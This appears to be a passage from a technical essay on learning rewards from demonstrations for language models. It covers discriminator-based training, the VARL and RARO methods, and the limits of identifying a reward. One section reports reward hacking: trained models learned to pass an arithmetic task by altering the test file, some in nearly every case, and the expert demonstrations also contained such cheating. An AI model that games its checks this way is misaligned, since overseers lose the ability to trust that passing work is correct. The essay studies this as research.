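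A real discriminator never outputs exactly one half, and its errors matter more as the true differences shrink. Many of these methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Standard GRPO also divides each score's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Two responses that score 0.51 and 0.49 therefore get the same weight in training as two that score 0.9 and 0.1, although the smaller difference is probably noise.

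### Freezing the reward

An engineer could avoid this by training the discriminator once and then freezing it. In theory, a single perfect discriminator is enough. Let $p_0$ be the starting policy and $p_E$ the expert. The ideal log-odds are $\log(p_E/p_0)$, and the policy that maximises them with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ for leaving $p_0$ is proportional to

$$p_0(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

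At $\beta = 1$ this is exactly the expert's distribution. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy in the example gives answer A 98.5% of the time, and with a weaker penalty it gives almost nothing else. So even with a perfect frozen reward, the policy overshoots if the penalty is too weak, as it usually is in practice. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty weight of 0.001. GRPO rescales the scores, which changes the penalty's effective strength, but not by enough to bring it near 1.

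A second problem with a learned discriminator is that its training data come from the expert and the starting policy, but reinforcement learning moves the policy towards outputs that neither produced. The discriminator's scores for these outputs are extrapolations, and training pushes the policy towards those scored too high.

Ye and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and smaller Qwen and Llama models as students. In one version, they fine-tuned a student on the teacher's responses, trained a discriminator on that student's outputs for two epochs, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's responses averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. When they kept updating the discriminator alongside the student, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

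Refitting did not fully remove the drift towards longer responses. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 tokens per response on the same test set after training, up from 322 before. On all four test sets, it wrote longer responses than both the teacher and its own starting model. An ideal discriminator would have penalised this, because length makes the student's responses easy to distinguish from the teacher's. Ye and colleagues chose among saved versions of each model partly by whether the response length was acceptable, so the final figures may understate how far length drifted during training.

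### The alternating update

Methods that refit the discriminator differ in detail, but most follow these steps:

1. Fine-tune the policy on the demonstrations, and train the discriminator to tell the demonstrations from the policy's responses.
2. Draw a batch of prompts with their demonstrations, and have the policy write several responses to each prompt, often eight.
3. Score every response with the current discriminator.
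4. Subtract the average score for the prompt, and raise the probability of responses that score above it. The subtraction also removes the constant for each prompt that demonstrations cannot determine.
5. Train the discriminator for one step, with the demonstrations as positives and the new responses as negatives. Then return to step 2.

Skipping either the discriminator's or the policy's warm-up in step 1 lowered the student's score in experiments by Ye and colleagues. They had GPT-4o score answers on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full procedure and 49.0 without the discriminator's warm-up, slightly below the 49.2 from SFT alone. Without the policy's warm-up, it scored 49.7. They suggest that the two sources of answers are then so far apart that the discriminator separates them too easily to give useful feedback.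 Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one also lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score, from 48.9 to 47.8.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, keep the policy and the discriminator balanced by skipping the discriminator's update whenever its accuracy on the latest batch is 80% or more. They also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

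A discriminator trained only on the latest responses can also lose its ability to detect an old trick, which lets the policy return to it. In one *Escaping the Verifier* experiment without a store of past answers, the critic's reward began to swing violently after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labelled every comparison a tie. Ma and colleagues took half of each discriminator batch from recent history but updated the policy only on fresh responses. On average over four chat test sets, their students scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than students trained with Ye and colleagues' procedure, depending on the judge and the student model.

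It is also possible to do without a trained discriminator. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, use a frozen copy of the starting model as the feature map $\phi$ and take features from its internal activations at three depths. A sampled continuation $\hat y$ of a prompt with demonstration $y$ earns

$$2\,\phi(\hat y) \cdot \big(\phi(y) - \mu_\pi\big),$$

where $\mu_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector for that prompt. Averaged over demonstrations, the weights point from the policy's average to the expert's, as in Abbeel and Ng's method with a single policy on the list. Although the features are fixed, the reward changes with the policy and vanishes on average when the two averages agree. In tests on coding and translation, the method beat SFT and roughly matched reinforcement learning with a task-specific checker. It leaves behind no grader for new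 prompts, because computing the reward for a prompt requires a demonstration for that prompt.

### What a saved discriminator is good for

The expert's log-probability for an output is the policy's log-probability plus the discriminator's log-odds. When the policy matches the expert perfectly, the log-odds are zero, so everything learned about the expert is in the policy. Grading outputs then means going back to the policy's likelihood, which is biased towards short and conventionally worded answers.

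The discriminator retains a more useful signal when its negatives include responses from earlier policies. Suppose the policy now matches the expert at 80% A and 20% B, and half the negatives come from earlier policies that split evenly. The negatives are then 65% A and 35% B, and the ideal log-odds are 0.77 higher for A than for B. The negatives give every response at least half the probability the expert gives it, so the ideal log-odds can never exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69. They can fall without limit for a response that earlier policies often gave and the expert rarely gives. The discriminator is therefore better suited to catching mistakes that earlier policies made than to recognising unusually good responses.

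How many mistakes the reward can detect depends on how far back its stored outputs go. Ma and colleagues' store covers about 16 steps of a 748-step run, so the policy's early failures drop out long before the run ends. Damani and colleagues draw half of each batch of negatives from a random sample of the whole run, which should preserve more of the early failures. Neither store contains mistakes that the policy never made.

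A saved discriminator can therefore be used to resume the training run it came from, and it may filter out errors like those in its recent training data. Using it to train a new policy from scratch would mean freezing it again, which risks the exploitation that Ye and colleagues observed. There is also little reason to treat one saved version as the expert's settled preferences, because the critic at different training steps may prefer vastly different answers, according to *Escaping the Verifier*. R-AIRL is partly an exception, since it labels traces by whether they reach the expert's answer, and these labels stay informative after the policy has learned to write like the expert.

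The demonstrations may be more useful to keep for later grading than the discriminator, because one can use them to fit a new discriminator against the model being graded and then test it on that model's outputs.

### Why learn a reward first?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same demonstrations as inverse reinforcement learning, needs no second network and is far more stable. A reward model cannot contain more information about the expert than the data it learned from. Samples from the policy add none, because no expert looks at them. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training a policy on a learned reward nevertheless works better in practice.

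They first prove that, under idealised conditions, fitting a reward to preference pairs and then finding its best policy, with an entropy bonus, gives the same policy as fitting a policy to the pairs directly. The proof assumes that the available rewards are exactly the log-likelihoods of the available policies. The two methods then agree because the best policy for the reward $\log \pi$ is $\pi$ itself.

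They prove a similar result for demonstrations. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats the demonstration as the preferred response and the policy's own sample as the rejected one. In a linear version of the method, the samples contribute nothing to the average update, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

What remains is the SFT update.

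In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, however, the longer route won. They used human preference pairs to train Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. Both routes started from the same SFT model and used the same algorithm, DPO. The direct route applied DPO to the recorded pairs. The longer route trained a reward model on those pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data changed.

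Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to judging being easier than generating. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy needs the right direction at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, a simple reward is easier to learn than the complicated policy that is best for it. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while the direct route searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if both models can represent the required solutions, the longer route amounts to maximum likelihood over this smaller set.

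An implicit reward offers no such shortcut, because learning it is as hard as learning the policy. Computing the reward from the policy takes only a logarithm, without the reinforcement learning needed to get a policy from a reward.

This explanation predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as generating, and Swamy and colleagues tested it in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, which makes generation easy, and the longer route gained at most about one point. Second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L overlap, so a judge has to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. The longer route gave no improvement, although another round of direct training helped slightly, so the model hadn't reached its ceiling. In ordinary summarisation, reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as larger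 ones did, which suggests that judging is simpler than generating.

The two tests support the explanation without ruling out others. Two-word summaries have little room to differ in quality. Under almost any theory, a reward model that never learned ROUGE-L would also fail to help. Swamy and colleagues describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it.

All these experiments used preference pairs, but the researchers argue that the same reasoning covers demonstrations. Ye and colleagues' results are consistent with this argument. On the Dolly test set, which their training data didn't cover, SFT lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while adversarial training raised it to 50.4. On the main test set, the SFT student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the adversarially trained student did, but scored lower.

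When the reward is learned from demonstrations, a preference for simple functions will also lead the discriminator to the simplest difference between expert and policy. That difference may be length or punctuation, so a reward can be simple and easy to learn without being a good one.

### Combining demonstrations with a correctness check

Damani and colleagues avoid relying on demonstrations for everything. Their method, verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL), multiplies two quantities:

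$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}] \cdot D(\phi(y), x).$$

The first factor is 1 if the output passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise. The second is the discriminator's estimated probability that the output came from the demonstrations. Failed outputs get zero reward whatever their style, so only policy outputs that pass are used to train the discriminator, alongside the demonstrations. This prevents it from lowering its loss just by recognising obvious failures.

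Using $D$ instead of the log-odds matters because log-odds can be negative. If correct outputs averaged −0.5 while incorrect ones earned 0, the policy would earn more by producing incorrect outputs. $D$ is always positive, so a correct output always earns more than an incorrect one. When the policy matches the demonstrations perfectly, $D$ is one half everywhere and the demonstrations no longer provide a signal, but a correct output still earns 0.5 and an incorrect one 0.

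Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks. They compared it with SFT, with the discriminator's reward alone, and with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses only the automatic check.

**Bug fixing.** The demonstrations were 22,000 human corrections to faulty Python programs from programming contests. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, VARL raised the share of fixes that passed all the tests from 50% to 65% on 500 new programs. RLVR was about as accurate, but it tended to rewrite the program from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL's edits were close in size to the human ones.

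**Stories.** The demonstrations were 25,000 popular stories from a Reddit writing forum, and the model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because stories can't be checked objectively, the first factor came from Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which compared each story with a human one. The discriminator worked on short descriptions of plot, style and tone, also written by Gemini. In the final evaluation, judged by GPT-5.5, VARL raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, where 50% would be parity. RLVR did marginally better on win rate but much worse on variety. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of those by people or the other methods.

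**Arithmetic with a flawed check.** The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and it returned both its solution and the file that tested the solution, so it could pass by altering the test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations and cheated this way in 10% of them. Training with VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training with a test the model couldn't alter, and the model cheated in about 1% of cases. With RLVR, the model learned to cheat almost every time. Its cheating rate stayed above 96% even when a KL penalty was added to keep it close to the SFT model, at every penalty strength tested.

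Multiplying the two quantities matters most on this last task. If they were added, a cheating output would receive a reward of at least 1 and an honest failure at most 1, so training would favor cheating even when the discriminator clearly detected it. With multiplication, a detected cheat receives almost no reward. Adding and multiplying gave similar results on bug fixing, where a fix has to pass genuine tests to receive the first point.

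The 1% figure is lower than the theory alone would predict. An ideal discriminator trained on current outputs compares how often the expert and the policy cheat. With cheating in 10% of the demonstrations and hardly any by the policy, it would treat cheating as a sign of the expert and score it well above one half. But cheating rose briefly around step 30, and the store of old outputs may have kept those examples among the negatives for the rest of the run. If so, the low figure depends partly on that brief rise, and another run with the same imperfect demonstrations might end up with more cheating.

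### What demonstrations teach easily

Training on the discriminator's reward alone led to small edits in bug fixing but did not improve accuracy. The discriminator could have used correctness to help distinguish human fixes from the policy's. If every human fix was correct and half of the policy's were, a score that detected only correctness would have had an AUC of 0.75. Damani and colleagues explain that edit size is directly visible in the demonstrations, while correctness is only implicit. A classifier can estimate edit size by comparing two versions of a program, but to judge correctness it has to predict what the program will do.

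The same applies to the other things VARL learned from demonstrations. The tone of a story is stated in its description, and an altered test file differs from the original, so a classifier can detect both from a single output. VARL learned these properties without anyone having to define them, which is an advantage over an automatic check. Values are harder to learn this way when judging whether an output satisfies them requires information outside the text or a long calculation. A human programmer surely cares more about whether a fix works than whether it is short, yet the recovered reward captured mainly the preference for short fixes.

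VARL's discriminator may be part of the problem, along with the demonstrations. It is a language model with a classification layer, and it classifies outputs without writing out any reasoning. A more capable discriminator might learn more from the same demonstrations.

### A critic that reasons

The critic in *Escaping the Verifier* is more capable in this sense, because it reasons in writing before it picks the expert's answer from a pair or declares a tie. The method, called relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation (RARO), has no automatic check. Reinforcement learning trains one language model as both critic and policy in the same batches, and the model reasons in both roles.

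On mathematics, the critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0 for picking the wrong one and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it should pick an answer only when it is more than 55% confident. The policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. As the answers become equally good, the critic declares ties instead of guessing, which gives the policy a steady reward instead of a noisy one, although the training signal still vanishes at a perfect match. After about 150 steps, the critic declared a tie in around 70% of comparisons.

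The researchers tested RARO on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which four numbers must make 24, on the DeepMath collection of mathematics problems, and on poetry. The table gives accuracy for the first two and the win rate against published human poems for the third, with GPT-5 as the judge:

| Task | Model size | SFT | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
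| DeepMath | 1.5B | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath | 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 1.5B | 2.3% | 7.8% | – |
| Poetry | 3B | 2.3% | 17.2% | – |
| Poetry | 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On Countdown, RARO closed about 80% of the gap between SFT and training with a true check. On DeepMath, it closed between 37% and 64%, with larger models doing better. Swamy and colleagues' explanation would predict this difference between the tasks, because checking a Countdown answer takes one short calculation, while judging a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again. The DeepMath comparison with SFT is not entirely fair, though, because the researchers removed the worked solutions, so SFT trained the model to answer without reasoning. At 7 billion parameters, the SFT model scored slightly below the untrained model's 44.2%.

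RARO shows that demonstrations can teach correctness without a separate check, at least when the critic can reason through the problem. In the most direct test, removing the critic's reasoning on DeepMath with the smallest model lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the level of SFT, because the critic labelled everything a tie. VARL's discriminator alone also failed to improve accuracy much on VARL's version of Countdown, where checking the arithmetic should have been easy. The two set-ups differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. For instance, RARO's critic has the expert's answer beside the policy's, so it can detect when the final answers disagree.

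VARL's correctness check is still useful, because RARO scored 7 to 10 points below RLVR on DeepMath and needed more training steps on Countdown. Where a reliable check exists, it makes sense to use it and rely on demonstrations for the rest.

The critic's usefulness after training also depends on the task. With four critic votes per match, the knockout tournament that improved the smaller models' DeepMath answers also raised Countdown accuracy from 54.4% to 75.0% and the 7-billion-parameter model's DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. On poetry, the tournament left the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate at 25.0% and raised the 3-billion-parameter model's from 17.2% to 21.9%, a difference within sampling error. Training against the critic had made the largest model's poems about four times as likely as those of SFT to beat a human poem, but the critic's votes barely distinguished the better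 poems from the worse ones.

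## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Even with unlimited demonstrations from a perfectly consistent expert, more than one reward fits. Some of these rewards differ in ways that never affect which output scores higher, but others would lead a reader to opposite conclusions about what the expert valued. So a feature of a recovered reward counts as a finding about the expert only if every reward that fits the demonstrations shares it.

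### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

The simplest case is a constant reward, which makes any behaviour optimal and so fits any demonstrations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and then needed a rule for choosing one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes a penalty they used, which pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few states. The resulting reward is easy to read, but it doesn't show that the expert cared about only a few states, because the penalty favours such a reward whatever the expert cared about.

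Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constant-reward example makes the problem look more hopeless than it is. If the expert also earns a bonus for entropy, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, then under a constant reward only the bonus affects its behavior, and it acts at random. If the expert is instead penalized for departing from a reference policy, a constant reward would lead it to copy that policy, so an expert who departs from the reference must have some other reward.

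For text, the constant has to be added once to each whole response. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every token raises the total for a 300-token response by 20 points more than for a 100-token response, which changes behaviour. Theorems that determine a reward "up to a constant" usually assume a process that runs forever or for a fixed number of steps, where adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change behaviour.

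Potential shaping, which adds the bonus $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ that AIRL tries to absorb, is a subtler problem. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

Suppose someone asks "Can you come on Friday?" and each word of a two-word reply earns a reward. Let $\Phi$ be 2 after "Sorry", −1 after "Yes", and 0 at the prompt and at the end. With $\gamma = 1$, shaping adds $\Phi$ to the reward of the first word and subtracts it from the reward of the second:

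| Reply | Original word rewards | Shaped word rewards | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, no" | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 0 |
| "Sorry, busy" | 0, 1 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| "Yes, fine" | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| "Yes, gladly" | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2 |

Someone who coloured the words by reward would conclude from the original reward that the expert likes to open with "Yes", and from the shaped reward that the expert prefers "Sorry". Demonstrations can't show which reward the expert has, because the expert would give each of the four replies with the same frequency under either one.

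### What each kind of data settles

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains for a range of data sources. They treat a data source as a function that turns a reward into data. If two rewards produce the same data, no amount of it can tell them apart. Their theorems list the changes to a reward that leave each kind of data as it was. Translated to text, where the transitions are deterministic, the main results are:

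| Data | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of an expert who always chooses optimally | Which responses are best | How much worse the others are |
| Behaviour of a noisily rational expert | Differences in total reward between responses to the same prompt | A constant for each prompt, and the split across tokens |
| A numerical score for every complete response | Every total | The split across tokens |
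| Noisy choices between complete responses, including responses to different prompts | Differences between all totals | One overall constant, and the split across tokens |
| Noisy choices between fragments of responses | Every token's reward | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |

All of this assumes unlimited data and a known level of noise. Noise helps because how often a judge picks the better response shows how much better it is, whereas a judge who never errs shows only which one is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, picking the better response 73% of the time means a reward gap of one point, and 95% means a gap of about three. Skalse and colleagues warn that these estimates depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

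Ordinary preference data fall short of the fourth row. Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the pairs leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt, as demonstrations do.

The last row looks like a way to find out what single tokens are worth, but I expect it to be hard to use.

The annotator must judge only the reward within the fragment. But someone comparing the openings "Sorry" and "Yes" will naturally think about how each reply will probably continue, so their judgment will mix the reward of the opening with the value of what follows.

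How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues consider it harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. It is harmless for picking the best of several responses to one prompt, because neither the constant nor the split affects the choice. But it matters for finding the step where a solution went wrong. R-AIRL's token scores could locate planted errors because its labels tracked correctness, and ordinary demonstrations don't come with such labels.

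Given a reference policy and $\beta$, demonstrations determine the difference between the scores of two whole responses to the same prompt. This difference is $\beta$ times the difference between the responses' log-ratios to the reference policy. We can therefore infer which response scores higher if the reference policy is right, and by how much if $\beta$ is right too. Doubling the assumed $\beta$ doubles every gap, and changing the reference can reverse the order, as it did in the earlier example with three answers. We can't learn anything about the expert from whether a score is positive or from comparing scores across prompts.

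Even this much requires the expert's full distribution of responses to the prompt, but a typical dataset has only one response per prompt. Different prompts also share no states, so without some restriction on the reward, demonstrations for one prompt don't constrain the scores for another. Any generalization between prompts comes from the feature map or neural network that represents the reward.

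### Would more environments help?

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains the ambiguity by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. A policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, the values of the states. The Friday example has three states in which the expert makes a choice (the prompt, "Sorry" and "Yes") and six word rewards. The policy supplies three numbers, and the other three are the constant for the prompt and the two values of $\Phi$.

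Using each token's log-probability as its reward amounts to setting all the state values to zero. According to Cao and colleagues, methods that do this tacitly assume a short-sighted expert, who picks each action without considering its consequences.

A second environment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose two experts have the same reward but face different transition rules, or discount the future at different rates. Each policy gives an equation for the same immediate reward, so subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward and leaves linear equations in the values of the states. If the two environments differ enough, these equations have one solution up to a constant, and the reward can be calculated from it. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when one shaping in the first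 environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong reward.

Text has only one transition rule, which adds the chosen token to the end, but different discount rates would work in principle. Suppose the same expert writes once with $\gamma = 1$ and once with $\gamma = 0.5$, and nothing after the end of the text has any value. How often the expert stops at a given prefix under each rate gives the difference between the prefix's two values. How often the expert chooses the token that leads to that prefix gives a second equation, in which the two values have weights of 1 and 0.5. Together, the equations determine both values, and every token's reward follows, apart from the constant for each prompt. But if we asked a writer to give each word half the weight of the one before, we couldn't be sure that the writer had complied.

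Kim and colleagues show that demonstrations in a single environment are sometimes enough to determine the reward. When transitions are deterministic and the expert earns an entropy bonus, the expert's behaviour determines the total reward of every path from a given start, up to a constant. Each total gives an equation in the rewards of single steps, and the equations have only one solution if the agent can combine the same steps in enough different ways. They give the example of a neuroscientist who wants to know what a mouse in a maze values, and advise building the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is.

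A prefix of a text, by contrast, can be reached by only one route. The Friday example gives four totals for six word rewards. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token replies, each with one total, but there are 50,000 more token rewards than totals, one for each possible first token. The gap grows with longer replies.

An analyst can settle the split by restricting the reward. For example, if "sorry" must earn the same reward wherever it occurs, the analyst can estimate that reward by comparing replies with and without the word. The estimate depends on the restriction, which is false if the expert likes an apology after a mistake but dislikes one before a refusal.

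### Why AIRL's guarantee does not cover text

The recovery theorem that Fu and colleagues proved for AIRL also requires that the true reward and the learned one depend only on the current state, not on the action. All states in the environment must be linked as well. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

Under these conditions the method can work well. In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward, while the version that also used the action recovered a shaped one. Fu and colleagues also learned a reward from a simulated four-legged body and used it to train a body with two disabled legs. Training on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for reusing the policy learned by GAIL.

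In text, two prefixes share a predecessor only if they are identical up to the last token. "Yes, fine" and "Yes, gladly" are linked because both follow "Yes", but "Sorry, busy" can only follow "Sorry", so it is linked to neither. No chain of links connects prefixes that have different predecessors, so the linking condition fails. Cao and colleagues prove that, with deterministic transitions and discounting, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Where it fails, one can add $c$ to the reward of a prefix and subtract $c/\gamma$ from the reward of each one-token continuation without changing the expert's behaviour.

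In theory, treating all finished texts as a single stop state with zero reward avoids this problem. Every prefix can lead to that state, so it links all prefixes except the prompt, and the state-only reward becomes unique up to a constant for each prompt. With $\gamma = 1$, a token's reward is then the total reward for stopping just after it minus the total reward for stopping just before it.

This split is unique but not very informative. Writers rarely stop in the middle of a sentence, so the first word of a new sentence gets a large penalty and its full stop gets a large reward, whatever the sentence is about. Any set of totals can be split this way, so no behaviour could contradict this way of dividing the credit.

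### Comparing two recovered rewards

Two rewards can look very different and still describe the same preferences, so comparing their raw numbers is a mistake. EPIC, a distance from Adam Gleave and colleagues (2020), and STARC, a family of distances from Joar Skalse, Lucy Farnik and colleagues (2024), both remove differences due to shaping and scale before measuring how far apart the rewards are.

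For text, we can compare two rewards more simply. We score the same responses with both, using each response's total rather than its token scores, and subtract each reward's mean score for each prompt. If $\beta$ is uncertain, we also divide each reward's centered scores by their standard deviation before comparing them.

Suppose one reward gives three replies to a first prompt 1, 2 and 3 points, and three replies to a second prompt 11, 12 and 13. Another reward gives the same replies 3, 2 and 1, and 13, 12 and 11. The correlation over all six replies is 0.95, although the two rewards rank every pair of replies to the same prompt in opposite order. If we subtract each prompt's mean score under each reward, the correlation becomes −1.

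If the two analysts used different reference policies, their rewards aren't directly comparable. Adding $\beta \log p_{\text{ref}}$ back to each reward before subtracting the means expresses both relative to a uniform reference. The comparison also depends on which responses are chosen, because two rewards may agree on ordinary responses and disagree on the strange ones that a policy finds when it is trained on either reward.

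### When the expert's rationality is unknown

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a planner, and it includes all of the expert's skill, biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward.

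An expert who answers every question about medicines with "Ask your doctor" might value caution and act on it. The expert might also value nothing and give this reply out of habit, or hate sending people to the doctor and reliably act against that preference. All three explanations predict the same replies, however many questions the expert answers.

The model of an imperfect expert has room for all three explanations once the reference policy and $\beta$ are unknown. If $p$ is the observed distribution of responses, each row below reproduces it exactly:

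| Explanation | Reference policy | Noise parameter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Uniform | $\beta$ | $\beta \log p$ |
| Indifferent | $p$ | $\beta$ | 0 |
| Anti-rational | Uniform | $-\beta$ | $-\beta \log p$ |

In fact any reward $r$ will do, because the reference policy can make up the difference:

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

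Multiplying this by $\exp(r/\beta)$ gives back $p$. Demonstrations therefore determine the differences in reward between whole responses only if the reference policy and the sign of $\beta$ are known.

Observing the expert in more environments doesn't help, because a habit can determine what the expert does in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant acting on the expert's behalf does, some reward that fits the expert's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

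A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the anti-rational one, even though it seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The program for the true explanation contains a planner and a reward that together generate the behaviour. A short addition turns this into the indifferent explanation by running the program, storing the behaviour as a habit, and setting the reward to zero. Another short addition produces the anti-rational explanation by flipping the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The false explanations can therefore never be much longer than the true one.

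They prove this for any programming language in which these additions are short. They also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably longer than the simplest false ones, because a realistic account of human bias needs so much detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that captures this has to include the size of the effect for each product. Someone also has to decide that the effect is a bias and not a preference, and a record of the purchases does not contain that decision.

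The conjecture seems plausible, but the sign problem doesn't depend on it. If the true explanation and its mirror image are about equally simple, we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

The theorem applies to an analyst who has only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations, but real analysts usually have more information. For example, when the expert is a language model, its developers may know that training pushed it towards higher reward. They could not get this evidence about the planner from any set of outputs.

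### Which wrong assumptions do harm

Most analysts assume the expert is noisily rational, which is never exactly true of people. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong such an assumption can be before it leads to a wrong reward. They call a model of the expert robust to an error if an analyst who makes the error still always recovers a reward equivalent to the true one. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the two rewards to have the same best policies, and their stronger one requires them to put all policies in the same order.

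Their main tool is a lemma that an error is harmless exactly when the expert's real behaviour is what the assumed model would predict for some equivalent reward. They also prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way only if they differ by shaping, a positive scale factor, or changes that average out over random next states.

Together with the results of Skalse and colleagues, this shows that a wrong noise level is the only error the noisily rational model can tolerate under the stronger standard. Shaping and changes that average out have no effect on a noisily rational expert's behaviour, so only the scale factor remains. If the true $\beta$ is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, the recovered reward is half the size of the true one and still ranks everything correctly.

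A recovered reward ranks individual responses to one prompt correctly as long as the ratio of the expert's probability to the reference probability rises with the true reward, even if the analyst assumes the wrong form of noise. But such a reward can still mislead someone who compares policies. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and the analyst recovers 0, 9 and 10. The ranking is right, and so is every best-of-N choice. Under the recovered rewards, however, a policy that always gives B averages 9, while one that gives A and C equally often averages 5. Their true averages are 1 and 5, so the analyst would prefer the worse policy.

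An analyst who misjudges how far ahead the expert looks can rank replies in the wrong order. Suppose an expert chooses each part of a reply only for its immediate reward. The expert can open with a joke worth 1, which always leads to an answer worth −5, or with a plain sentence worth 0, which always leads to an answer worth 5. With $\beta = 1$, the expert opens with the joke 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes that the expert considers the reward of the whole reply will conclude that the joking version is better by one point, when its total reward is actually nine points lower.

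In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate study how much an error matters, not just whether it does. The logarithm in the expert model makes the recovered reward especially sensitive to small changes in the frequency of rare responses. If typing errors raise the frequency of a bad response from one in a million to one in a thousand, the expert's behaviour changes by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but at $\beta = 1$ the recovered reward for that response rises by 6.9 points.

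### Narrowing the choice

If an analyst knows the expert's biases, the model can include them. Armstrong and Mindermann review work that infers preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or overweighting the near future. Including the biases prevents false conclusions, but it doesn't always let the analyst infer what the expert prefers. In the example with the joke, an analyst who knew that the expert was short-sighted would no longer conclude that the joking version was better. The demonstrations would still provide no evidence of how the two answers compare, because each opening led to only one answer and the expert never had to choose between them.

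Another approach is to learn the planner from data. One could give the expert tasks with a known goal, observe how the expert pursues it, and use the result to infer unknown goals in other tasks. This requires the expert to make similar mistakes in both cases, but a writer paid for each correct answer may well take more care than one who is chatting.

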